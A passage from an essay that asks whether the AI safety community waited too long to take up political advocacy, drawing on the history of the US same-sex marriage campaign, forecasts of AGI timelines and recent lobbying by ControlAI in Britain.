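The American campaign for same-sex marriage, the subject of a case study published by Coefficient Giving, built that kind of capacity long before it could win. In 1991 three couples sued Hawaii for the right to marry. Leading gay rights organisations had declined to take the case because they thought it was too early. In 1993 the state's supreme court unexpectedly ruled that Hawaii would need a compelling reason to refuse them.

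The backlash was as bad as the cautious organisations had feared. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage that year. Over the next sixteen years about thirty states wrote bans into their constitutions, which are much harder to change than ordinary laws.

But the campaigners used those years to build an organisation. They founded Freedom to Marry in 2003, and in 2004 a group of foundations began pooling money for the cause. After losing a vote in California in 2008, they studied why and started talking less about legal benefits and more about love and commitment. They lost another vote in North Carolina in May 2012, but that November they won all four state votes on marriage. When the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, Gallup put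 public support at 60%.

This history supports both sides of the argument about AI. Acting early brought on bad laws, and the worst of them lasted almost twenty years. But the movement learned how to win from its early defeats, and it's hard to see how it could have learned that by waiting. The comparison is imperfect, because the couples knew exactly what they wanted and no large industry stood to lose money if they got it.

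People in AI safety may have drawn the wrong conclusion from their forecasts. In 2017 many of them saw no hurry to enter politics because AGI seemed decades away. But if AGI was that far off, then was the safest time to make political mistakes, because the movement might still have had time to recover from even a twenty-year backlash.

### Judging the advice

Arguments about the early community's record often treat three questions as one: whether the advice to avoid advocacy was reasonable at the time, whether people followed it for too long, and whether the reasons for it were true. Someone could reasonably answer yes to some and no to others.

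It was reasonable to advise against promoting an AGI bill in 2017, because no such bill could have passed and its details would probably have been wrong. Even Segerie, who now wants far more advocacy, thinks the community was probably reasonable to conclude in 2022, on the evidence it had, that outreach would be done badly and backfire.

The case for restraint was weaker from the start as advice against building any lobbying capacity. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That was a bold forecast for its time, and people who believed it had good reason to build some lobbying capacity as a precaution. A group the size of Green-Lowe's would have cost a fraction of what CSET did. klevanoff had made the case for early influence in 2017, so this criticism doesn't rest only on hindsight.

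The charge that people followed the advice for too long is strongest for the period from 2020 to 2022, when they could already see which companies and what kind of system a law should cover. Green-Lowe estimated that it might take three years to build a strong political movement and about two and a half more to pass a federal law and put it into effect. On that schedule, a movement that began when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 could have had federal rules in force around the end of 2025. One that began with the open letter of March 2023 would have to wait until the autumn of 2028. These dates are guesses, and California moved faster, but a delay of about three years could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

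Staying out of politics could have been a decent decision even if the reasons for it were wrong. In a LessWrong discussion after ChatGPT's release, a researcher at OpenAI wrote that the people most worried about AI had been far too pessimistic about governance. Someone who had shared that pessimism from about 2018 to 2021 agreed that they had been wrong to assume nothing would alarm enough people to change the politics. But the OpenAI researcher also thought that the wave of interest in regulation couldn't have happened before ChatGPT. If so, the pessimists were wrong about what governments would eventually do, but they lost little by it before late 2022.

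Advocates now have some direct evidence against the old fears. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them had publicly backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Alfour concluded that the people who had warned against such directness were wrong. They were wrong about British lawmakers in 2025, at least, though a lawmaker risks much less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law. Those lawmakers had also all heard of ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2017, and nobody knows how many would have replied to the same email then.
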